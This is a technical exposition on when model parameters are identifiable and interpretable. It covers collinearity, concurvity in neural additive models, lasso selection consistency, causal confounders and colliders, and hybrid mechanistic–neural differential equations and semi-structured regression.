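$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b_1) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i (X_{i1} - \bar X_1)^2} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - r^2}.$$

The first factor is the variance we would get with uncorrelated doses, and the second is the variance inflation factor. With more than two inputs, $r^2$ becomes $R^2$, the share of the variation in $X_1$ that a regression on all the other inputs explains.

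| Correlation $r$ | Variance inflation factor | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 22 |

If each coefficient in a study would have a standard error of 1 with uncorrelated doses, a correlation of $r = 0.99$ raises it to 7.1. True coefficients of $(3, 0)$ could then easily produce estimates of $(9, -6)$. The two errors nearly cancel in the sum, which has a standard error of only about 1 if both doses vary equally, so the estimates spread out along the line $b_1 + b_2 = 3$.

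More data of the same kind would help here, though it would not with an exact tie. About 50 times as many patients would bring the standard error back to 1. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, uses this point to criticise the habit of distrusting any regression whose inflation factor exceeds 4 or 10. In his example, a hypothetical study with a factor of 20 estimates the coefficient more precisely than one with a factor of 1.25, because it has 397 cases instead of 100 and its inputs explain 90% of the variation in the outcome instead of 40%.

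A common response to collinearity is to drop an input. Penn State's *Detecting Multicollinearity Using Variance Inflation Factors*, a page of course notes, uses data on 20 people with high blood pressure. The other five inputs explain 88.12% of the variation in weight, mainly because heavier people have more body surface, so the coefficient of weight has a variance inflation factor of $1/(1 - 0.8812) = 8.42$. The notes suggest dropping body surface area and pulse, which lowers the adjusted share of explained variation only from 99.44% to 98.97%. This is sensible for predicting blood pressure, but the coefficient of weight now includes whatever surface area contributes. Reading it as the effect of weight alone assumes that surface area has no effect, much as we assumed $b_2 = 0$ for the tablet.

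Checking the correlations between pairs of inputs can miss non-identifiable coefficients. If ten inputs are independent and have equal variance, and an eleventh is their sum, the eleventh has a correlation of only 0.32 with each of the others, but the eleven coefficients are still non-identifiable.

### Concurvity

In an additive model, the shape functions can create dependence that a correlation between the raw inputs doesn't reveal. There is concurvity if some function $h_i$ of one input satisfies

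$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \ne i} h_j(x_j)$$

on the data. As Zhang and colleagues show, we can then add any multiple of $h_i$ to the curve for $x_i$, subtract the same multiple of each $h_j$ from the other curves, and leave the predictions almost unchanged. The sum-to-zero condition doesn't prevent this, because we can centre all these functions first.

*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Let $Z$ be normal with mean zero, $X_1 = Z$ and $X_2 = |Z|$. The two inputs are uncorrelated, so their variance inflation factors are 1. But if the outcome equals $X_2$, an additive model can fit it perfectly with a straight line in $X_2$, a V-shaped curve in $X_1$, or any mixture of the two. More flexible curves make it easier for one input to reproduce another's effect, so neural additive models are especially prone to this problem.

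The problem has had practical consequences in studies that relate daily deaths to air pollution. These studies use smooth curves to account for season and weather, which also vary with pollution. According to Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004), statisticians found in 2002 that a widely used program for additive models could overstate the effects of pollution and understate their uncertainty, and the discovery delayed a US review of air quality standards. *A New Variance Estimator for Parameters of Semiparametric Generalized Additive Models* (Flanders, Klein and Tolbert, 2005) reports that the program stopped fitting too soon by default, which was easy to correct. The program also used an approximation for the variance that is inaccurate under concurvity. In simulations, the resulting variances were up to 50% too small, which makes intervals up to about 29% too narrow.

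Even a correct interval can only report how uncertain each curve is. To see how different the explanations can be, Zhang and colleagues used a simulation that Kovács had devised in 2022. It has seven inputs, of which $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Two of the others are

$$X_5 = X_3^2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_6 = X_2^2 + X_4^2 + \text{noise},$$

where $X_4$ depends on $X_2$ and $X_3$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The outcome is

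$$Y = 2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin(X_6) + \text{noise},$$

with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The direct causes of $Y$ are therefore $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$. Neural additive models that used these three inputs had an average test error of 0.528 over five random starts. Models that used $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_6$ had an error of 0.539. The gap is about as large as the variation between random starts.

The second set works because $X_5$ is close to $X_3^2$, so a curve like $X_3^6$ can approximate $X_5^3$. One model uses $X_5$ to explain this part of the outcome, while the other uses $X_3$ with a differently shaped curve. Changing $X_5$ directly would change $Y$, but a model without $X_5$ could not predict that change.

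With ideal curves, the true set would fit the data slightly better than the other, because $X_5$ contains some noise of its own that affects $Y$. The errors would be 0.5 for the true set and about 0.5025 for the other, so a modest imperfection in training can hide the difference.

### Penalising correlated curves

Siems and colleagues propose to discourage concurvity during training. They add a penalty to the prediction error, equal to a chosen weight $\lambda$ times the average absolute correlation between pairs of fitted curves:

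$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(X_i), f_j(X_j)\big)\right|.$$

The justification is a short proof that uncorrelated curves can't cancel out. Suppose several curves, none of them constant on the data, are uncorrelated with each other but add up to a constant. The sum then has zero covariance with any one of the curves. Because the other curves are uncorrelated with that one, this covariance also equals that curve's variance. The variance is therefore zero, so the curve is constant on the data, which contradicts the assumption.

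In practice, the penalty removes much of the cancellation. On the California housing data, unpenalised models often gave large, opposing contributions to population and number of households, two strongly related inputs. With the penalty, both contributions were small, and the importance of each input varied less between random starts. The average correlation between curves fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the typical prediction error rose by about 10%. For some pairs of related inputs, such as latitude and longitude, the importance scores split into two clusters, because training tended to select one input of the pair, and which one depended on the random start.

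The same thing happens more clearly when two inputs are identical. Siems and colleagues generated an outcome equal to $X_1$ and trained models on $X_1$ and an exact copy, $X_2$. Without the penalty, the models used both inputs. With it, each model relied mainly on one input, which was no more likely to be $X_1$ than $X_2$. When the correlation was 0.9 instead of 1, the main input was $X_1$ more often.

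The penalty helped in Kovács's simulation. The best-fitting penalised model ranked the true direct causes, $X_1$, $X_6$ and $X_5$, as the three most important inputs, whereas the best unpenalised model ranked $X_4$ and $X_2$ above $X_5$. But $X_2$ still had an importance of 0.070 in the penalised model, not far below the 0.088 of $X_5$. A conventional penalty on the size of the contributions also put the three direct causes first.

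The proof does not make the curves unique, however. It shows that one set of uncorrelated curves can't add up to a constant, but two different sets can still give the same predictions. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both equal to $x$, which is uniform between $-1$ and 1, and that the outcome is $x$. Consider the curves

$$f_1(x) = \tfrac12 x + |x|, \qquad f_2(x) = \tfrac12 x - |x|.$$

They add up to $x$, so they fit perfectly. Their covariance is $\tfrac14\mathrm{Var}(x) - \mathrm{Var}(|x|) = \tfrac1{12} - \tfrac1{12} = 0$, so the penalty is zero too. Yet a reader would conclude that raising $X_1$ lowers the outcome when $X_1$ is below zero and raises it when $X_1$ is above zero, and that $X_2$ does the reverse, although the outcome has neither turning point.

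Zhang and colleagues had already objected in 2025 that uncorrelated curves need not be understandable. They trained neural additive models on the function

$$\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2,$$

with normal inputs whose correlation was 0.9. As they increased the weight of the penalty, the two fitted curves became less correlated but remained dependent in a non-linear way, so it was still hard to say what each input contributed. They suggest penalising every kind of dependence and not only correlation.

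Some of the odd behaviour in their example may come from fitting the wrong kind of model, because the minimum is an interaction that no additive model can reproduce. But the curves with the false turning points show that the difficulty remains when the additive form is correct. A stricter penalty might exclude those curves, but it could not justify choosing $X_1$ over an identical $X_2$.

### Sparse models and the lasso

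Another way to choose among related inputs is to look for a model that uses few of them. The lasso does this by adding the absolute values of the coefficients to the squared error. For two inputs, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i - b_1X_{i1} - b_2X_{i2})^2 + \lambda\,(|b_1| + |b_2|).$$

The lasso penalty, unlike the ridge penalty, can make some coefficients exactly zero, so people often assume that the inputs with nonzero coefficients are the ones that matter.

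On the tablet data, the lasso does not determine which drug matters. If two non-negative coefficients add up to $s$, their penalty is $\lambda s$ however we divide the sum. In a large sample of patients taking 2 units of each drug, the solutions for $\lambda = 1$ are all the non-negative pairs that add up to 2.875, including $(2.875, 0)$, $(0, 2.875)$ and $(1, 1.875)$. The lasso does exclude pairs such as $(100, -97)$, because their penalty is much larger. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove the general result for identical inputs. They also show that any strictly convex penalty gives identical inputs equal coefficients, as ridge regression did for the tablet. Their elastic net has this property and combines the lasso and ridge penalties. They designed it for problems such as selecting genes, where a group of related inputs may belong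 in the model.

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that tied lasso solutions can select different inputs. For a given positive $\lambda$, all the solutions make the same predictions on the data and have the same total penalty, and no two of them give an input opposite signs. On one data set with five observations and ten inputs, two algorithms returned different solutions, one with four nonzero coefficients and the other with three.

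Ties have probability zero if the inputs come from a continuous distribution, even when there are more inputs than observations. But a solution may be unique only because of the choice of units, which also affected ridge regression. If we record the first drug of the tablet in half-units, its penalty halves, and the lasso has a single solution, which assigns the whole effect to that drug. If we record the second drug in half-units instead, the lasso assigns the whole effect to that one. Rescaling both inputs to the same spread, as analysts usually do, brings back the tie.

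### When the lasso selects the right inputs

When inputs are merely correlated and only some have nonzero coefficients, we can also ask whether the lasso selects exactly those inputs as the sample grows. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) gives an almost necessary and sufficient condition for this.

In this example, two independent inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are relevant and have positive coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. A third input, $X_3$, is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. All three have mean 0 and variance 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we halve the squared error in the lasso formula and assume the sample is large enough to ignore chance variation.

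1. If the lasso leaves out $X_3$, it shrinks the other two coefficients by $\lambda$, to $\beta_1 - \lambda$ and $\beta_2 - \lambda$.
2. The residual is therefore $\lambda X_1 + \lambda X_2$ plus noise.
3. The covariance of $X_3$ with this residual is $0.6\lambda + 0.6\lambda = 1.2\lambda$.
4. An input stays out of the model only if its covariance with the residual is at most $\lambda$ in size. Since $1.2\lambda$ is larger, $X_3$ enters.

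Reducing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because both sides of the comparison shrink together. If the correlations are 0.4 instead, the covariance is $0.8\lambda$ and $X_3$ stays out of the model. The irrelevant input enters the model when it can make up for enough of the shrinkage in the relevant inputs' coefficients.

Zhao and Yu call the general requirement the irrepresentable condition. Let $C_{11}$ be the covariance matrix of the relevant inputs, $C_{21}$ the matrix of covariances between irrelevant and relevant inputs, and $\mathrm{sign}(\beta_{(1)})$ the list of signs of the relevant coefficients. The condition is that every entry of

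$$\left|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_{(1)})\right|$$

is less than 1. In words, regress each irrelevant input on the relevant ones, give each resulting coefficient the sign of that relevant input's effect, and add them up. In the example this gives $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$ or $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. (The sufficient version of the condition requires the values to stay a fixed distance below 1 as the sample grows.)

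If $\beta_1$ were negative, the two contributions of 0.6 would cancel and the condition would hold. Zhao and Yu demonstrated the effect of this sign with 1,000 simulated observations in which the irrelevant input was $\tfrac23X_1 + \tfrac23X_2$ plus independent noise. With true coefficients of 2 and 3, the lasso brought in the irrelevant input first and never dropped it, so no value of $\lambda$ gave the right selection. With $-2$ and 3, a suitable $\lambda$ did. An analyst can't check the condition directly, since it depends on which inputs are relevant and on the signs of their effects.

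The lasso can keep selecting the wrong inputs even when every coefficient is identifiable and every estimate is consistent, as in the failing case. The three inputs satisfy the rank condition, and least squares estimates all three coefficients consistently, including the true value of zero for $X_3$. The variance inflation factor for $X_3$ is $1/(1 - 0.72)$, or about 3.6, which is below even the stricter of the cut-offs that O'Brien criticises. The lasso coefficients also converge to the true values. Solving the equations gives $X_3$ a coefficient of about $0.71\lambda$, which goes to zero as we reduce $\lambda$ but isn't zero at any small positive value, so the lasso still selects $X_3$. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves that lasso coefficients can converge in this way even in larger problems that violate the irrepresentable condition.

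Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several problem sizes and counted how often the condition held when all the relevant coefficients were positive.

| Number of inputs | One in eight relevant | Half relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 33.8% |
| 16 | 93.7% | 8.9% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 1.3% |
| 64 | 68.6% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% |

Real inputs may be less correlated than these random ones. With $q$ relevant inputs, the condition holds whenever all correlations are safely below $1/(2q - 1)$. This limit is a third for two relevant inputs, but only about 0.05 for ten.

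The failure comes from the lasso's shrinkage, not from sparse models in general. In the same setting, comparing all subsets of inputs with a criterion that penalizes each extra input selects the right ones in large samples, though the number of subsets soon becomes unmanageable. Setting small least-squares estimates to zero also works. A cut-off of $n^{-1/4}$ shrinks more slowly than the estimation error, so it eventually removes all the true zeros and nothing else. At 10,000 observations the cut-off is 0.1, while the errors are of the order of 0.01. According to *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012), applying a cut-off to the lasso's estimates and refitting also works under much weaker conditions than the irrepresentable condition. So does the adaptive lasso, which runs the lasso a second time with smaller penalties on the inputs that had large coefficients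 the first time.

All these guarantees assume that a linear model with some zero coefficients generated the data. They don't help with the tablet, where $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ are equally sparse. If both drugs work and the true coefficients are $(1.5, 1.5)$, choosing the sparsest model always gives a wrong answer.

### Confounders and colliders

So far we have said that an input "matters" if it has a nonzero coefficient in the equation that generated the data. But someone deciding on a treatment wants to know what changing the input would do. They may not be able to learn this from a regression coefficient, even if they know it exactly, because the coefficient depends on which other inputs are in the regression.

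A confounder is a common cause of an input and the outcome. Let $B$ be the severity of a patient's illness, with variance 1, and suppose that doctors give sicker patients more of a drug, so that the dose is $X = B + e$, where $e$ is independent and also has variance 1. Now let $Y$ be blood pressure itself, with

$$Y = -X + 3B + \text{noise}.$$

Each extra unit of the drug lowers blood pressure by 1. But a regression of $Y$ on the dose alone has a slope of $+0.5$, because patients on high doses are sicker. Adding $B$ to the regression recovers the true effect of $-1$.

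Adding every available variable can bias the estimates, because some variables may be colliders. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and including it in a regression creates an association between them. Suppose that a drug $X$ has no effect on blood pressure $Y$, that the two are independent, and that a symptom score $C$ equals $X + Y$. Then $Y = C - X$, so a regression of $Y$ on $X$ and $C$ explains all the variation in $Y$ but gives the drug a coefficient of $-1$. Without $C$, the regression explains none of the variation and correctly gives the drug a coefficient of zero.

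To decide what to include, we therefore need to know which variables cause which, and the data only partly determine this. Suppose $X$ causes $Y$, where $X$ is normal with variance 1 and $Y$ is $0.6X$ plus normal noise of variance 0.64. Both variables then have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The joint distribution is the same if $Y$ instead causes $X$, with $Y$ normal with variance 1 and $X$ equal to $0.6Y$ plus normal noise of variance 0.64. But raising $X$ by one unit would raise $Y$ by 0.6 in the first case and would not change $Y$ in the second.

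Two causal structures are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences between variables, including those that hold once we condition on other variables. The chains $X \to M \to Y$ and $X \leftarrow M \leftarrow Y$ and the common cause $X \leftarrow M \to Y$ are equivalent because in each, $X$ and $Y$ are dependent but become independent once we condition on $M$. The collider $X \to M \leftarrow Y$ isn't equivalent to them, because there $X$ and $Y$ are independent until we condition on $M$.

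Colliders can therefore reveal some directions. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent of each other but both are related to $X$. Suppose also that fixing $X$ makes $A$ and $B$ dependent on each other, but leaves each independent of $Y$. Neither $A$ nor $B$ can be an effect of $X$, because they are independent of each other and both related to $X$. If $Y$ caused $X$, fixing $X$ would also make $A$ dependent on $Y$, which it doesn't. So if $X$ and $Y$ are related, $X$ must cause $Y$ in every structure that fits these facts.

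van Aalst and colleagues describe algorithms that carry out this reasoning on many variables and allow for unobserved common causes. The output marks which directions remain open, and further algorithms work out whether a particular effect has the same value in every structure that is left. If it does, the effect is identifiable even though the full structure isn't. The reasoning assumes that no two causal effects cancel exactly, and with limited data the algorithms can also miss a weak dependence and draw the wrong structure from it. Prior knowledge can close some of the open questions. A person's genetic variants, for instance, are not an effect of their diet. But a false assumption can exclude the true structure without leaving any sign in the data.

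To show what happens when analysts choose inputs by fit instead, they simulated a drug that lowers blood pressure. Besides the dose $X$ and the pressure $Y$, the data contained three variables:

- $A$ affects the pressure only through the dose.
- $B$ affects the dose and shares an unobserved cause with the pressure.
- $C$ is a common effect of two unobserved variables, one of which influences the dose and the other the pressure.

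| Inputs in the regression | Estimated effect of the dose on pressure |
|---|---|
| $X$ | Positive (wrong sign) |
| $X$, $B$ | Negative (correct) |
| $X$, $A$, $B$, $C$ | Positive (wrong sign), with the best fit |

The regression with all four inputs explained far more of the variation in blood pressure than the correct one. Testing it on new patients from the same source would not reveal the error, because $C$ carries information about the pressure. A rule against using anything measured after treatment would not prevent the error either, because neither the dose nor the pressure causes $C$, and an analyst could have recorded it before treatment.

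van Aalst and colleagues then put each estimated dose effect into a simple mechanical model of the arteries, where it changed the resistance to blood flow. After a sudden increase in dose, the version based on $X$ and $B$ followed the true fall in pressure. The version based on the best-fitting regression predicted a rise.

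## Do mechanistic parameters keep their meaning when a neural network is added?

In the blood pressure example, the estimated effect of the dose entered the model of the arteries as a single number. Hybrid models go further by combining equations the modeller trusts with a flexible function that learns the rest from data. In a universal differential equation, a neural network or similar function replaces an unknown term in a differential equation, and training fits the network and the remaining parameters together. People still want to read those parameters as rates of decay, growth or recovery, but can do so only if the network can't absorb the terms that contain them.

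### A decay rate that the network can absorb

Suppose that a protein promotes its own production. If $X$ is the amount of protein, $f(X)$ the unknown rate of production and $d$ the unknown rate of decay, then

$$\dot X = f(X) - dX.$$

Loman and colleagues show that neither $f$ nor $d$ is identifiable, even from perfect records of $X$ from every starting amount. We can replace $d$ by any other number $d^*$ if we also replace $f$ by

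$$f^*(X) = f(X) + (d^* - d)X.$$

Then $f^*(X) - d^*X = f(X) - dX$, so the rate of change at each level of $X$ is the same as before. The data determine this net rate, but not how it divides into production and decay.

For example, let the true values be $f(X) = 2X^2/(1 + X^2)$ and $d = 0.5$. At $X = 1$, the cell makes protein at rate 1 and loses it at rate 0.5. With $d^* = 1$, it makes protein at rate 1.5 and loses it at rate 1, so the net gain is still 0.5. If a drug blocked production, the amount of protein would halve in about 1.4 units of time if $d = 0.5$ but in about 0.7 if $d = 1$, so running that experiment would reveal $d$.

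The same problem can occur in one equation of a larger system. It arises when a term with an unknown parameter depends only on inputs of $f$, and neither that parameter nor $f$ appears in any other equation. Loman and colleagues give the example of an oscillator with position $X$ and velocity $V$, where $\dot X = V$ and

$$\dot V = f(X) - kX - cV.$$

The function $f$ can compensate for any change in the stiffness $k$, but not for a change in the damping $c$, because $f$ doesn't depend on the velocity.

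### What assumptions about the function restore

Prior knowledge of $f$ can reduce the ambiguity. Loman and Baker work out the effect of three assumptions when the true production rate levels off, as with $2X^2/(1 + X^2)$, which approaches 2 as $X$ grows.

| Assumption about $f^*$ | Decay rates still allowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It levels off at large $X$ | $d^* = d$ only | Its slope tends to $d^* - d$, which must be zero |
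| It never decreases | $d^* \ge d$ | The same slope can't be negative |
| It is never negative, for any $X$ | $d^* \ge d$ | Otherwise the term $(d^* - d)X$ eventually outweighs $f(X)$ |

In the example, $d^* = 0.3$ would give a negative production rate at $X = 10$ ($1.98 - 2 = -0.02$), so the last two assumptions exclude it. Both allow $d^* = 1$, so only the levelling-off assumption excludes both values.

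These results assume that we know how $f^*$ behaves at every $X$, but an experiment covers a limited range. Within that range, non-negative production means only that $\dot X + d^*X \ge 0$, or $d^* \ge -\dot X/X$. The protein must decay at least as fast as the steepest proportional fall we observe. If $X$ only rises during the experiment, requiring non-negative production excludes no positive decay rate. Assuming that production levels off also doesn't constrain the decay rate if the data stop too early, because a function can follow the wrong curve over the observed range and level off beyond it.

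Loman and Baker fitted three versions of the model to the same simulated data. In one, they knew $f$ exactly. In another, they knew only that it had the form

$$f(X) = \frac{vX^n}{X^n + K^n},$$

a Hill function, which biologists often use for gene activation. In the last, a neural network replaced $f$. All three fitted the data equally well. The first two gave a narrow range for $d$, but the network version allowed a broad range with almost the same likelihood. The Hill function succeeds because it levels off, so it can't take on an extra linear term.

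The likelihood of the network version eventually fell at large values of $d$. Loman and Baker think this was because their small network couldn't represent such steep, nearly straight functions. An analyst might easily have mistaken the drop for an upper limit on $d$ set by the data.

### When the equations add no mechanistic content

A neural differential equation uses a network for the entire right-hand side and assumes no mechanism. If we observe every variable, the data give both the state of the system and its rate of change, so the right-hand side is identifiable. In the protein example, the data determine only the right-hand side. Fitting $\dot X = f(X) - dX$ is therefore equivalent to fitting $\dot X = F(X)$ with a network for $F$, and the reported value of $d$ is arbitrary.

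Loman and colleagues prove the same for larger, fully observed systems in which every equation adds its own unknown function of all the variables to a term with unknown parameters. In one of their examples, microbes feed on a nutrient. If the growth and consumption laws are both unknown functions of the amounts of microbes and nutrient, these functions can offset any change in the decay parameters, and the hybrid model is no more mechanistic than a neural differential equation.

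A little knowledge about the functions can change this. In a version of the Lotka–Volterra model of prey $X_1$ and predators $X_2$,

$$\dot X_1 = \alpha X_1 + f(X_1, X_2), \qquad \dot X_2 = \delta X_2 + g(X_1, X_2),$$

where $f$ and $g$ describe the interaction between the species. An interaction must vanish when either species is absent. Without predators, the prey then grow at exactly the rate $\alpha$, and adding a multiple of $X_1$ to $f$ would break the rule. If we observe both species, $\alpha$, $\delta$, $f$ and $g$ are all identifiable. In practice, we would also want data from periods when one of the species is scarce, since that is where the rule separates growth from interaction.

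### A second variable that separates production from decay

A different arrangement of the equations can also make both unknowns identifiable. Suppose that two proteins activate each other and decay at the same rate:

$$\dot X_1 = f(X_2) - dX_1, \qquad \dot X_2 = X_1 - dX_2.$$

We observe only $X_2$. Eliminating $X_1$ by the input-output method gives

$$\ddot X_2 + 2d\dot X_2 + d^2X_2 - f(X_2) = 0.$$

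The function $f$ depends on the level of $X_2$ but not on its slope, so it can't absorb the term $2d\dot X_2$. If $X_2$ is at the same level at two moments but has slopes of 1 and $-1$, the terms $d^2X_2$ and $f(X_2)$ are the same at both, so the second derivatives differ by $4d$. Once we know $d$, the equation gives $f$ at every level $X_2$ reaches. Loman and colleagues prove that observing only $X_1$ would also be enough, provided $d$ isn't zero and $f$ has no flat stretches.

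This result depends on the shared decay rate. If $X_1$ decays at rate $c$ and $X_2$ at rate $d$, the equation becomes

$$\ddot X_2 = -(c + d)\dot X_2 + f(X_2) - cdX_2,$$

and observations of $X_2$ determine only $c + d$ and the function $f(x) - cdx$. Take $c = 0.8$ and $d = 0.3$, the values that Loman and colleagues used in a simulation. An analyst who wrongly assumed a shared rate would estimate it as 0.55. Since $0.55^2 - 0.8 \cdot 0.3 = 0.0625$, the learned function would be $f(x) + 0.0625x$. The fit to $X_2$ would be perfect, although both decay rates and the function were wrong.

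Observing $X_1$ instead makes $c$, $d$ and $f$ identifiable unless $f$ is a straight line. In the simulation, the 25 best fits all agreed with the true function when the data came from $X_1$, but varied widely when the data came from $X_2$. This is surprising because $f$ is a function of $X_2$, and it is a good reason to check identifiability before choosing what to measure. Knowing the starting amounts of both proteins would also remove the ambiguity.

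A function can even be non-identifiable when it is the only unknown. In the system

$$\dot X_1 = f(X_2) - X_1, \qquad \dot X_2 = (X_1 - 1)X_2,$$

the second equation holds whatever units we use for $X_2$. If we observe only $X_1$, we can double $X_2$ throughout and stretch $f$ horizontally to match. We can then learn the shape of $f$ but not its horizontal scale.

### How much finite data recover

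Loman and Baker used simulated data to study the effects of limited, noisy measurements. They replaced one or more functions in each model with networks of at most 12 hidden units and started each fitting procedure from 100 to 400 random points. They calculated profile likelihoods for the parameters, refitting the network's weights and the other parameters at each step.

For the functions, they compared the curves from an ensemble of fits, usually 100 to 200, that started from different random points and all matched the data at least as well as the true parameters did. They didn't compare weights, because different weights can give the same function. If the curves differ widely, the data don't determine the function. Close agreement is weaker evidence, since there might be other functions that fit equally well but that the network can't represent or the optimiser didn't find. With real data,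 the true parameters are unknown, so one would need another standard for a good fit.

One test used the two proteins with a shared decay rate $d$, which Loman and Baker call an extended self-activation loop. With precise measurements of $X_1$ alone, the profile for $d$ was broad, the recovered functions varied and the predictions of $X_2$ were wrong. The non-identifiability was practical rather than structural, because denser and much more precise measurements of $X_1$ recovered both $d$ and $f$.

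Measuring both proteins nearly removed the ambiguity, even with more noise. The equation $\dot X_2 = X_1 - dX_2$ contains no unknown function, so it gives $d$ directly when we observe both variables. A Hill function with unknown constants did only slightly better than the network, whichever proteins were measured. For other parameter values and another starting state, though, the Hill function had a measurable advantage.

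Adding a network did much more harm in a model of an insect population with eggs, larvae and adults. The network replaced the formula for how the death rate of larvae depends on crowding. Loman and Baker measured larvae and adults, estimated the rate at which adults lay eggs, and predicted the number of eggs. They had to treat four other rates as known, because the model is otherwise structurally non-identifiable.

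Replacing the known death rate with a formula with unknown constants, and then with a network, made the estimate of the egg-laying rate much less precise, the recovered functions much less consistent with each other, and the predictions of egg numbers much less accurate. As the data for the network version improved, the interval for the egg-laying rate narrowed more slowly than the prediction error and the disagreement between functions shrank. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that the parameters are equally well determined.

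Adding more unknown functions doesn't always make the rest of a model harder to recover. Loman and Baker replaced two functions with networks in a model of three interacting species, all of them measured. The decay rate stayed well determined, and learning one function had little effect on how well they recovered the other.

Building assumptions about a function's shape into the network can help a great deal. In a chain of four species, each of which represses the next, Loman and Baker measured only the last one. An unconstrained network did poorly. Requiring the network to decrease and to stay between the function's true lower and upper bounds determined the decay rate almost as precisely as knowing the whole function did. This constrained network also did better than a Hill function with unknown constants, although the Hill function was fitted without the bounds. Bounds this tight may not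 be available for a real system.

### A learned function in place of a wrong formula

A flexible function can also protect the other parameters from a mistake in the model. Loman and Baker simulated an epidemic in which $S$ people are susceptible and $I$ are infected:

$$\dot S = -B(S, I)\,S, \qquad \dot I = B(S, I)\,S - \gamma I.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the recovery rate and the true infection rate is $B = \beta S^{\alpha_1}I^{\alpha_2}$, but most textbooks assume $B = \beta I$. Loman and Baker fitted the textbook model to data on $I$. It matched the data closely, but its profile for $\gamma$ was narrow and centred on the wrong value, and it predicted too large an outbreak. The model's error was fairly small in this case. With a network for $B$, the profile was consistent with the true $\gamma$ and barely wider than with the correct formula.

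Even such a flexible $B$ doesn't absorb the recovery term, because the curve of $I$ limits the possible values of $\gamma$. For any proposed $\gamma$, the curve implies that people become infected at the rate $\dot I + \gamma I$. This rate can't be negative, so $\gamma$ must be at least $-\dot I/I$ at every moment. The total number of new infections also can't exceed the number of people susceptible at the start, which gives an upper limit on $\gamma$. The two limits are close together if nearly everyone catches the disease, but they can be far apart if the outbreak ends early, so a single curve from such an outbreak might leave $\gamma$ poorly determined.

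The protection also covers only the part of the model that the network replaces. If the true recovery rate changed over time, a constant $\gamma$ would still be wrong.

### Regression with a neural network

Statisticians have the same problem with semi-structured networks, which add a neural network to an ordinary regression. The average outcome is

$$\beta_0 + x^\top\beta + g(x, z),$$

where $g$ is the network and $z$ stands for further inputs, such as an image or a text. Analysts want to interpret $\beta$ and use $g$ to improve the predictions. But as Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, point out, we can add any linear function of $x$ to the network and subtract it from the regression without changing a prediction.

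*A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) defines the structured part, $\beta_0 + x^\top\beta$, as identified if we can't move any nonzero amount $\xi$ (a vector with one entry per observation) from it to the network without changing the loss. To identify it, we have to stop the network from representing linear functions of $x$.

The usual method is orthogonal projection. Let $X$ be the matrix of structured inputs, including a column of ones for the intercept, and let $u$ be the vector of the network's outputs on the data. If the columns of $X$ satisfy the rank condition, the matrix

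$$P = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

turns $u$ into $Pu$, the fitted values from a regression of $u$ on $X$. Replacing $u$ by the residual $u - Pu$ removes everything in the network's output that a linear function of $x$ could reproduce.

Rügamer, Kolb and Klein do this online, as part of the network, at every training step. Rügamer's later post-hoc method leaves training alone and corrects the result:

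1. Train the whole model without any constraint.
2. Regress the network's outputs on the structured inputs.
3. Add the resulting coefficients to $\beta$, and keep only the residuals as the network's contribution.

Suppose a drug's dose $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and its true effect is $x^2$. Training might give the structured part $5x$ and the network $x^2 - 5x$. A regression of $x^2 - 5x$ on $x$ has a slope of $-4$, so the corrected coefficient is $5 - 4 = 1$, and the network keeps only the curvature. Any other split of $x^2$ would give the same corrected coefficient.

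In Rügamer's simulations, the true coefficients lay between $-2.5$ and 2.5. Without a correction, the typical error in the estimates was mostly above 1.5, the average size of the true coefficients. Both the online and post-hoc methods usually recovered the coefficients well, though the online method sometimes left larger errors.

The online method's projection also removes the network's entire output if a training batch has fewer observations than there are structured inputs. The prediction for one case depends on which other cases are in its batch, unless one switches off the projection after training. The two methods can represent the same functions when there are more observations than structured inputs, but the online constraint makes training harder. The table shows the average squared prediction error on four benchmark data sets.

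| Data set | Additive model, no network | Network alone | Online projection | Post-hoc projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 119 | 22 | 113 | 14 |
| Concrete | 7.1 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 140 | 63 | 120 | 57 |
| Yacht | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The online version's predictions on most of these data sets were about as bad as those of a model with no network. All the methods performed about equally well on two others.

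Leaving out the correction can hide an effect completely. *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, Liew and colleagues, 2024) predicts the turning forces at people's joints from motion sensors. Before the correction, the interpretable part of the model showed no effect of a sensor on the shin, because the deep network had absorbed almost all of it. After the correction, distinct patterns appeared, although the predictions stayed the same.

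### What the projection assigns to the interpretable part

Regressing the model's predictions on the structured inputs gives the corrected coefficients. The interpretable part therefore receives everything that a linear function of $x$ can predict, whatever its source. In a large sample with a well-fitted network, the coefficients are the same as in an ordinary regression of the outcome on $x$, so the network improves the predictions without changing the meaning of $\beta$.

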